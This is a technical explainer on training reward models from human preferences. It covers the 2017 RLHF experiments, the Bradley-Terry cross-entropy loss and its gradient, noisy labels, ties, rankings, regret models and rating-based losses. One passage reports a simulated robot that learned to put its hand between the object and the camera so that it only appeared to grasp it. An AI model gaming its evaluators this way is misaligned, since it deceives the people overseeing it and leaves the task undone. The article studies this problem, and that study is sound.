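# Training a reward model on human feedback with cross-entropy loss and Adam

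## What is a reward model, and why train one on human feedback?

A reward model is a neural network that gives an agent's behaviour a numerical score. Engineers fit it to human judgements, most often choices between two examples of behaviour, and then use its scores in place of human judgements while the agent learns by trial and error. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed it on simulated robots and computer games, and today they use it mainly to train language models.

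In one example, a simulated robot called Hopper learns to do a backflip. Hopper is a single jointed leg inside a physics simulator. At each step of the simulation, the program that controls the leg, called the agent, receives an *observation*, which is a list of numbers such as the leg's height and the speeds of its joints. The agent returns an *action*, here three numbers that drive the joints. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, usually a neural network. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also supplies a *reward*, one number per step, and a learning algorithm gradually changes the policy to increase the total reward. A *segment* is a short sequence of steps, each stored as the observation the agent received and the action it returned. A person can watch a segment as a video clip.

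Writing the reward by hand is the awkward part. Anyone can recognise a backflip at a glance, but a reward has to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the code of one attempt, which works out as

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s),$$

where $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ the height, $s$ the speed of backward sliding, and $v$ a sum that grows when the joints push in the direction they are already moving. Because $b$ multiplies everything, a leg that does not rotate earns nothing. Nothing in the idea of a backflip fixes the 0.3, or any of the other coefficients. The formula took two hours to write, and OpenAI judged the flip it produced "a lot less elegant" than one learned from human feedback.

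A reward for a backflip can be written as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives harder examples, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where nobody knows how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensors. If the formula is only a rough approximation, the agent may maximise it without doing the job. Learning from demonstrations avoids the formula, but people can hardly demonstrate movements for a body so unlike their own.

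A person could in principle give the reward at every step, but it would take too long. The backflip policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, by OpenAI's count, while the human evaluator spent less than an hour on it. The evaluator compared about 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, or about 45 minutes of footage. The reward model learns from these comparisons to predict the person's judgement, and it can then score all 70 hours.

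### The training loop

The policy acts first, and because its parameters start out random, Hopper mostly flails in the beginning. Software records the behaviour and cuts pairs of segments from it. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models side by side, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed the human the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. They call this difference a crude measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

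Next, a person compares the two clips in each pair and chooses the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell". The software records a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards any pair marked "can't tell". The contractors in the study received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and a general instruction to pick the clip "in which better things happen". They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

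The reward model then learns from the labels. It scores every step in both segments and adds up the scores for each segment. Training adjusts the network so that the segment the human preferred tends to have the higher total. It does this by minimizing a cross-entropy loss, which the next section derives.

Finally, the policy trains on the reward model's scores as if they came from the environment. In principle, any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm works. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which gradually make rewarded actions more likely, because they work well when the reward keeps changing. The reward changes because the improved policy produces new behaviour, humans label some of it, and the reward model is updated on those labels. Policy training, labelling and reward-model training all run in parallel. The rate of labelling falls as training goes on, roughly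 halving each time the number of training steps doubles, but labelling continues because policies trained only on early labels can learn behaviour far from what people want.

A neural network computes its output with a large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. The reward model for the robot tasks was tiny by present standards, with two layers of 64 units, but the links between those layers alone have 64 × 64 = 4,096 parameters. A *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit the labels. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The network learns when the training program computes the gradient, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

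Training usually computes each gradient from a *batch*, a small random selection of the labels, because many rough steps make more progress than a few exact ones in the same computing time. An *epoch* is one pass through the whole training set, so with 900 comparisons and batches of 30, an epoch has 30 steps. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons of random play and trained the reward model on them for 200 epochs before the policy began to learn. Otherwise, an untrained reward model might have led the policy to learn bad behavior that later labels could not correct.

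A network with enough parameters can memorise its labels without learning anything that carries over to new clips. The usual check is to keep some labelled examples, the *held-out set*, out of training and measure the loss on those as well. In the 2017 study, each of the three reward models trained on as many random draws as there were comparisons, with repeats allowed. Such draws miss about $1/e$ of the comparisons (37%) on average, and the missed comparisons became that model's held-out set.

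### The 2017 experiments

Researchers had trained agents on human feedback before 2017. Knox and Stone's TAMER system of 2009 used scores that a person gave as the agent acted, and Akrour, Wilson and others had used comparisons, though in much simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks and to tasks with dozens of degrees of freedom. They asked people to compare clips of one to two seconds, while Akrour's group had asked people to compare whole runs. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time.

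The robot tasks would have needed far more comparisons to get the same result with single frames instead of clips. The model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand any clip, however short. The team chose the shortest length at which the time to judge a clip grew in proportion to its duration.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" measured success on tasks with a known true reward, which it hid from the agent. It blacked out the score on the Atari screen and removed the signal that an episode had ended, since a simulation that stops whenever the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad. On each task, it compared training on human labels with training on synthetic labels, produced by a program that always prefers the segment with the higher true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

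On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though their progress was less steady. Human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as synthetic ones. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward function also assigns reward to behaviour that usually leads to success. Human labels clearly beat synthetic ones on one task, which used a four-legged "Ant" robot. The contractors who gave the labels had been told to prefer an upright robot, which turned out to help.

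Training went less smoothly on the seven Atari games, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. Agents trained on synthetic labels came close to those trained on the true reward on Pong and BeamRider but never caught up on Breakout and SpaceInvaders. Human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels could not finish the first level, possibly because short clips are hard to interpret. On the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score. Random exploration rarely leads to passing a car, so an agent seldom learns anything from the score early on, but people gave credit for getting closer to passing.

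In these comparisons, each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the others average three or five, so small differences between human and synthetic labels mean little. The evidence that the method works at all on most of the tasks is much stronger.

Collecting the feedback was also cheap. The team estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, so cutting the number of labels further would not have saved much.

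Unlike the standard tasks, the backflip had no true reward. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat the movement from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with the other cars from about 1,300. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the same work, presents the backflip as something a non-expert could teach. But the original paper's authors supplied the labels for all three new behaviours themselves, so the contractors' results on the standard tasks are better evidence of what non-experts can teach.

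A reward model trained this way learns what the human approves of on the screen, which can differ from doing the task. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping. The evaluators labeled the behavior honestly, and the reward model may have fitted their labels well. Drawing lines in the scene fixed the problem by letting the evaluators judge depth.

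### Language models, and the method in 2026

The loop carried over to text with few changes. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes four steps: train a first summarising model, collect human comparisons between summaries, train a reward model to predict which summary people prefer, and fine-tune the summariser by reinforcement learning to score well. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the user's prompt takes the place of the observation, and the entire response counts as one action with one score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns its last internal state into a single number. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said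 it had used the same methods.

But text is harder to judge than a backflip. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that an annotator weighs correctness, safety, politeness and more, but the label records only which response the annotator preferred. Annotators also disagree. When Oprea and Bâra fitted ten language models to a public set of such comparisons, none reached 0.74 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfectly separating preferred from rejected responses gives 1.

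Some tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, need no human judge because a program can check the response. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses that check as the reward. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), RLVR is used mainly in mathematics and coding. RLVR now makes up a large part of the training that learned rewards once dominated. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on an openly released Nvidia model, describes a primary reinforcement learning stage with verifiable rewards, then a software-engineering stage, and finally RLHF to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people.

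The single-number reward model also has alternatives for tasks where no program can check the answer. *C2* (2026) repeats a common complaint that single-number models respond to superficial features and do poorly on material unlike their training data. One alternative is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one. Another is the generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment before it gives a score. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reads a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, then rates their helpfulness and ranks them.

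Researchers disagree about whether the written reasoning makes for a better reward. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies for the view that generative reward models generalise better than ordinary ones and are harder for a policy to exploit. Lambert, in an edition dated September 2026, writes that generative reward models tend to score lower than existing reward models on the standard tests. Both could be right, since a model could score lower on a fixed test and still be harder for a policy to exploit during training. The Nemotron report shows its own generative model improving on two public tests during training, but this does not establish that it is better than a reward model that outputs a single number.

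The newer designs still need preference data. Nvidia trained the generative model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* partly on a public collection of human choices between chatbot answers, using reinforcement learning instead of the usual cross-entropy loss. *C2* derives its rubrics from simple pairwise preferences. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a specialist "alignment teacher" that learns mainly by RLHF. Its generative reward model compares each response with a fixed one from another strong model and averages the scores over a rubric. The training mix includes newly collected preference data.

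## How do human comparisons become a cross-entropy loss?

A comparison records which of two items a person preferred, but a reward model gives each item a number. Training therefore needs a rule that turns the two numbers into a probability for each possible choice. The cross-entropy loss then measures how much probability the reward model gave to the choices people made.

### From scores to probabilities

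Most reward models use a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, every item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so Lambert writes the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the network's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

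$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.731 when the first is 1 higher, and 0.953 when the first is 3 higher. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, which is the logarithm of the odds, so each increase of 1 in the difference multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A score difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 points on the usual Elo scale.

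The logistic curve is an assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that a more general probabilistic model of rewards reduces to the Bradley-Terry model under specific assumptions about the distributions involved.

### From probabilities to a loss

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

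Suppose a reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The reward difference $\Delta$, which is the score of the preferred item minus the score of the rejected one, is 1, so the model gave the annotator's choice a probability of 0.731. Suppose two more labelled pairs have reward differences of 0 and 3. If the judgements are independent, the probability of all three labels is

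$$0.731 \times 0.5 \times 0.953 = 0.348.$$

Statisticians call this the likelihood of the labels, and training looks for the parameters that make it as large as possible. With thousands of labels the product becomes too small for a computer to handle, so the training program works with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A minus sign turns the quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise. Averaged over $n$ comparisons, the loss is

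$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \sigma(\Delta_k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_k}\right).$$

Both forms appear in the literature, and they are equal. With natural logarithms, the losses for the three pairs are 0.313, 0.693 and 0.049, for an average of 0.352. A pair with equal scores always has a loss of 0.693, the logarithm of 2, which is also the average loss of a model that only guesses.

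Reversing a label adds exactly the reward difference to the pair's loss. With a difference of 1, the loss becomes 1.313 instead of 0.313, and with a difference of 3, it becomes 3.049 instead of 0.049. If the annotator had made the opposite choice in the last of the three pairs, the average loss would have risen from 0.352 to 1.352.

The name "cross-entropy" comes from information theory, where it measures how well one probability distribution predicts another. If outcomes occur with probabilities $q$ and a model predicts probabilities $p$, the cross-entropy is $-\sum q \log p$. In a comparison of items 1 and 2, the label supplies $q$. Christiano and colleagues write it as a pair of numbers, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$, so each comparison adds

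$$-\mu(1)\log P(1 \succ 2) - \mu(2)\log P(2 \succ 1)$$

to the loss. When the person chose item 1, $\mu(1) = 1$ and $\mu(2) = 0$, which leaves only the negative logarithm of the probability given to that choice.

The logarithm also changes what the model learns. As Lambert points out, maximising the average probability of the labels is a different objective from maximising their average log-probability. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the model gives A a probability of $p$. The average probability of a label is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$, so training on that objective would push $p$ towards 1 even though 30% of people prefer B. The cross-entropy, $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, is lowest at $p = 0.7$, which corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. The minimum is 0.611 rather than zero because people disagree about this pair, and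 no reward model can achieve a lower loss on it.

### Segments and whole answers

For robots and games, the score of a segment is the sum of the scores of its steps. If $r(o_t, a_t)$ is the score of the observation and action at step $t$, the probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{t} r(o_t^A, a_t^A) - \sum_{t} r(o_t^B, a_t^B)\right).$$

If the three steps of clip A have rewards of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, and those of clip B have rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the totals are 2.0 and 1.0. The reward difference is again 1, so the loss for a label in favour of A is again 0.313.

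The policy can use a score at every step, but the human judged only the whole clip. If A's steps had scored 2.0, 0 and 0, the loss would have been the same. Training also pushes all three of A's step scores up equally, whichever moment impressed the person. The network can still learn to tell good steps from bad ones because it uses the same parameters for every clip. A movement that often appears in preferred clips and rarely in rejected ones tends to get a high score. The plain sum gives every step the same weight, though Christiano and colleagues note that giving later steps less weight would be just as reasonable.

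The reward model gives a language model's answer one score, which its added layer computes from the internal state at the final *token* (a word or piece of a word). In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, that internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The layer can also produce a number at every earlier token, but the standard loss doesn't use those numbers, so the reward model isn't trained to make them meaningful.

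In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven standard reward models on the same public set of preferences, starting from language models of different sizes. The reward models picked the preferred answer 84% to 94% of the time when they scored complete answers, but only 48% to 60% of the time when they scored the first half of each answer. Guessing would give 50%. Scoring unfinished answers, for example to find where a response went wrong, requires a different loss.

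Nikulkov's alternative adds two penalties to the usual loss, one on the squared difference between each token's score and the final score, and one on the squared difference between neighbouring tokens' scores. Accuracy halfway through the answer rose to between 58% and 89%, while accuracy on complete answers changed by less than one percentage point. In one test, the response listed the Fibonacci numbers but gave 10 instead of 8. The modified model's score fell sharply at the error and then partly recovered, while the standard model's scores jumped around throughout. A score halfway through is a prediction of how the finished answer will be rated, so it also depends on which model writes the rest.

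### The gradient

Training needs to know how the loss changes when the reward difference changes. Differentiating the cost of one comparison gives

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta}\right) = -\frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = -\sigma(-\Delta) = -\left(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\right).$$

The size of the gradient is therefore the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer.

| Reward difference | Probability given to the label | Cost | Size of gradient |
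|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 3 points has about 20 times the gradient of a pair that it ranks correctly by 3 points. Badly misranked pairs thus pull hardest on the reward model, and pairs it already ranks well have little effect. By the chain rule, the gradient for the network's parameters $\theta$ is

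$$\nabla_\theta L = -\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\nabla_\theta r(\text{preferred}) - \nabla_\theta r(\text{rejected})\right],$$

so a small step against the gradient raises the score of the preferred item relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ never exceeds 1, so a single bad pair cannot produce an arbitrarily large push on the reward difference. It never reaches zero either, so the loss by itself gives scores no reason to stop growing.

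### Mistaken labels

A pair can have a high loss because either the model or the label is wrong. If the model's rewards for a pair differ by 10 and a person picks the lower-reward option by mistake, the loss on that pair is about 10, because the model gives that choice a probability of about 1 in 22,000. People make mistakes far more often than that, even on easy pairs.

Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Half of the random answers go to each clip, so the probability of the observed label becomes

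$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05.$$

This probability always lies between 0.05 and 0.95. The loss on a wrong label is therefore at most $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0, and the loss on a label that the model predicts with complete confidence is still 0.051.

The change also affects which pairs matter most in training. The size of the gradient is now

$$\frac{0.9\,\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05},$$

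which peaks at about 0.63 when the model ranks a pair wrongly by 1.5 points. It falls to 0.44 at 3 points, 0.11 at 5 and less than 0.001 at 10. A label that flatly contradicts the model has almost no effect. This protects the model from slips, but it also means that the model learns very little from a correct label when its own scores are badly wrong.

Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10% figure and did not test it when they removed parts of their method one at a time. The standard language-model loss in Lambert's textbook has no such term, so a mistaken label keeps its full gradient.

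### Ties and rankings

The Bradley-Terry model allows only two outcomes, so a tie does not strictly fit. Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly between the two clips, setting $\mu(1) = \mu(2) = 0.5$. The loss is then the average of the losses for the two possible labels. It is 0.693 when the scores are equal, 0.813 when they differ by 1, and 1.549 when they differ by 3. The gradient with respect to the score difference $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.5$, which is zero only when the scores are equal, so training on a tie pulls the two scores together.

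A tied pair has a loss of at least 0.693 even when the model predicts it perfectly, so a dataset with many ties has a higher minimum loss. Two short clips from an Atari game often tie because neither contains any points, but Christiano and colleagues found that these ties still carry significant information as long as they are not too common.

A person who answers "can't tell" gives no evidence that the two clips' scores should be close, unlike a person who calls them equally good. Dropping the "can't tell" pairs avoids training the reward model to treat clips as equal when they may not be. It also leaves the model with no labels for the behaviour that people found hardest to judge, which it will still have to score during policy training.

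People can also rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. These comparisons are closely related because they share a prompt and each answer appears in several of them. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted. The researchers instead put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with nine answers counted no more than one with four.

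The Plackett-Luce model avoids splitting the ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best answer from all of them, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three answers that score 2, 1 and 0 and that the person ranked in that order, the probability is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} = 0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486,$$

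and the cost is $-\log 0.486 = 0.72$. With two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert gives the early open models Starling 7B and 34B as examples of its use.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 5 to the score of every step in the two robot clips above raises their totals from 2.0 and 1.0 to 17.0 and 16.0, but the difference is still 1. The probabilities, the loss and the gradient are therefore unchanged, so no number of comparisons between segments of equal length can show which set of scores is right. If one segment were a step longer than the other, adding 5 to every step would change the difference by 5, and the probabilities would change too.

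For language models, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the scores of all answers about South Africa and subtracting 2 from the scores of all answers about cooking doesn't change the loss. A higher score on one prompt than on another is therefore weak evidence that the model handled the first prompt better.

Liu, Shi and Sun explain this with a simple linear model. Let $\phi(x, y)$ be a list of features of prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and let the score be a weighted sum of those features with weights $\eta$. The reward difference is

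$$\Delta = \eta^\top\left[\phi(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - \phi(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\right].$$

Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A feature with the same value for both answers, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out, so the labels provide no information about its weight.

The scale of the scores is less arbitrary. Doubling a reward difference from 1 to 2 raises the predicted probability from 0.731 to 0.881, which changes the loss. But the right scale depends on how consistently people answer. A wide gap between scores can mean that one item is much better, or that everyone notices a small improvement.

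Because the labels don't determine the position of the scores, Liu, Shi and Sun recommend either imposing a normalisation rule or using the scores only to compare and rank. Christiano and colleagues shifted and scaled their scores to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread before passing them to the policy. They also normalised the scores from each of their three reward models separately before averaging them. Otherwise, a model with widely spread scores would have dominated the average. A fixed spread also keeps the size of the rewards steady for the policy's learning algorithm as the reward model changes.

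Normalising picks a constant, but it may not be the right one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a simple grid where an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to get there quickly. If 2 points are added to each step, the agent gains 1 point per step, and its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between equal-length segments fit both versions equally well. In such tasks, Knox and colleagues found that the usual method performed catastrophically unless they added a fix for the missing constant.

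The problem goes away if every episode has the same length, because a constant per step then adds the same amount to every policy's total. Christiano and colleagues fixed the length to hide clues about the task, and Knox and colleagues suggest that the missing constant may be another reason this practice is common. The problem also does not arise in the usual language-model setup, where each answer gets one score regardless of its length. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change which answer scores highest.

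### Do people judge on a single scale?

The Bradley-Terry model places every item on one scale, which is a strong assumption. If people prefer A to B by odds of 3 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1, the model predicts that they prefer A to C by 9 to 1. It also requires preferences to be *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

A group can break this rule even if each of its members is perfectly consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model minimizes its loss here by giving all three answers the same score, for a loss of 0.693 per comparison. A model that could assign each pair its own probability would reach 0.637.

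Equal scores can also hide disagreement. If half of the annotators strongly prefer a cautious answer and the other half strongly prefer a direct one, the fitted reward difference is zero, just as it would be if every annotator were indifferent. Rankings can hide inconsistent preferences, because a single ranking from best to worst cannot contain a cycle, even if the annotator would have produced one by judging each pair separately.

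Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend the Bradley-Terry model by arguing that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, not predict exact probabilities, and they show that the Bradley-Terry model does this. This is a good answer to the objection that real choices may not follow a logistic curve, but it does not help when preferences form a cycle, because then there is no right order to recover.

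The order of outcomes is also not always enough to choose a policy. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and wins the other half. The gamble is better on average if the win is worth 11 points and worse if it is worth 9, but the order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. A reward model that scores outcomes must therefore capture how far apart they are, which it can learn only from how often people's choices vary. If people always picked the better outcome, their comparisons would not show whether the gamble was better than the safe action.

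### Summed reward or regret?

For agents, the usual loss also assumes that a person adds up the rewards within each clip and tends to prefer the clip with the larger total. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where the clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall in a clip that stops just before the crash, while in another clip a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. Only the car that escaped has lost any points so far, so the clip of the car about to crash has the larger total.

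They propose that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that an agent can still earn from state $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\right).$$

A segment's regret is what the agent could have earned from the start of the segment, minus what it did earn during the segment and what it can still earn from the end. An optimal segment has zero regret, and any mistake makes it positive. The probability of preferring A to B is $\sigma(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A)$, and the cross-entropy loss stays the same.

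In the grid where each step costs 1 point, suppose the agent starts five steps from the goal, so $V^* = -5$. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away, so both earn −2. The first clip leaves three steps to go, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. The second leaves seven, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. Comparing the clips by summed reward gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. Comparing them by regret gives the first clip a probability of 0.98, which is surely closer to what people would choose.

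Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on people. They recruited subjects online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, in which a van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing subjects who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. With the game's true rewards and a fitted scale, regret predicted held-out preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The typical probability given to a person's choice was about 0.57 under regret and 0.54 under summed reward, so regret describes the preferences better, but both accounts leave a lot unexplained.

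The difference had more effect on policies when labels were scarce. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model usually did slightly better. Part of the dataset had been collected specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those extra pairs, that model did worse than a policy that moved at random.

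In the 2017 Enduro experiment, people gave credit for progress towards passing another car, which fits the regret account. Christiano and colleagues' clips also generally began from different states, and the two accounts can differ widely in such cases.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but engineers fit the usual model. The two models have the same form, which suggests that the fitted score of each step will approximate the negative of that step's regret, up to a constant. In any state, the best action has zero regret, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest score would still behave well. But the constant is undetermined, and in tasks of variable length it can cause the agent to learn to avoid finishing.

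Regret is harder to use because calculating it requires the best achievable reward from every state, which changes each time the reward model is updated. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using a set of policies prepared in advance and a reward that was linear in known features, which is much easier on a small grid than with a deep network. Using regret also means assuming that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in unfamiliar tasks.

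Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, accept that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler to learn and much research builds on it. For language models, the choice between summed reward and regret often makes no difference. Two answers start from the same prompt, so their starting values cancel, and both run to their end, so no reward remains to be earned. Since adding a token also has a predictable result, the regret formula reduces to the difference in reward. Summed reward and regret could give different results when people judge parts of a longer conversation or task.

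Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried changing how people answer instead of changing the model. Showing people the calculated regret or summed reward of each clip made their choices follow the chosen model closely, but this requires knowing the true reward in advance. Training people to judge by one of the models also worked, at least in the task they had trained on. When they were asked to apply a model in a new task, one of the models had no effect on their choices, possibly because the work was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question helped only in some cases.

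## How are ratings and pass/fail judgements used instead of comparisons?

A person can also judge one piece of behaviour on its own, for example by marking a robot's attempt as a success or a failure, or by rating a clip from "very bad" to "very good". The reward model then predicts the label from a single item, so the loss needs a different way of turning scores into probabilities.

### Pass or fail

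Suppose a reward model gives a robot's attempt to put a mug on a coaster a score $z$ of 1.2. The logistic function turns the score into a predicted probability of success, $p = \sigma(1.2) = 0.769$. If $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the *binary cross-entropy* is

$$L = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The loss is 0.263 if the person marked a success and 1.463 if they marked a failure. The gradient with respect to $z$ is $p - y$, which is $-0.231$ for a success and $0.769$ for a failure, so a "success" label pushes the score up and a "failure" label pushes it down more strongly.

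This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the second item's score fixed at zero, so shifting every score by the same amount changes the loss. Adding 5 to every score would not affect a comparison, but here it would raise $p$ to 0.998 and the loss on a failure to 6.2.

$z$ is the logarithm of the odds of success, which statisticians call the *logit*. Engineers can use either $p$ or $z$ as the reward. Both rank attempts in the same order but space them differently. A rise in $p$ from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the logit, while a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. The sign also matters if the agent receives the reward at every step and can affect when the episode ends. Because $p$ is always positive, the agent can gain by prolonging the episode. The logit is negative when failure is more likely than success, so the agent may gain by ending the episode early.

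### Ratings on a scale

For ratings, the model gives each point on the scale a probability, and the *multi-class cross-entropy* is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rating the person chose. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive all these probabilities from one number. Their reward model scores every step of a segment. The training program adds up the scores, giving later steps slightly less weight, and rescales the totals so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. Boundaries $B_0, B_1, \dots$ divide this range into classes. A segment with a rescaled total of $R$ belongs to class $i$ with probability

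$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(R - B_i)(R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R - B_j)(R - B_{j+1})}}.$$

The product in the exponent is negative only if $R$ lies between the two boundaries of the class, so that class gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ reflects how noisy the ratings are, and a larger $k$ makes the model more certain. With five equally wide classes, $k = 30$ and $R = 0.66$, the results are:

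| Rating | Probability | Loss if the person chose it | Push on $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad (0 to 0.2) | 0.00005 | 9.89 | 33.6 down |
| Bad (0.2 to 0.4) | 0.013 | 4.37 | 21.6 down |
| OK (0.4 to 0.6) | 0.287 | 1.25 | 9.6 down |
| Good (0.6 to 0.8) | 0.590 | 0.53 | 2.4 up |
| Very good (0.8 to 1) | 0.110 | 2.21 | 14.4 up |

In practice the classes are rarely equally wide. White and colleagues set the boundaries so that each class holds as many segments as the person put in it. If someone rates 60 of 100 segments "bad" on a two-point scale, the 60 segments with the lowest totals make up the "bad" class. This lets the method adapt to harsh and lenient raters.

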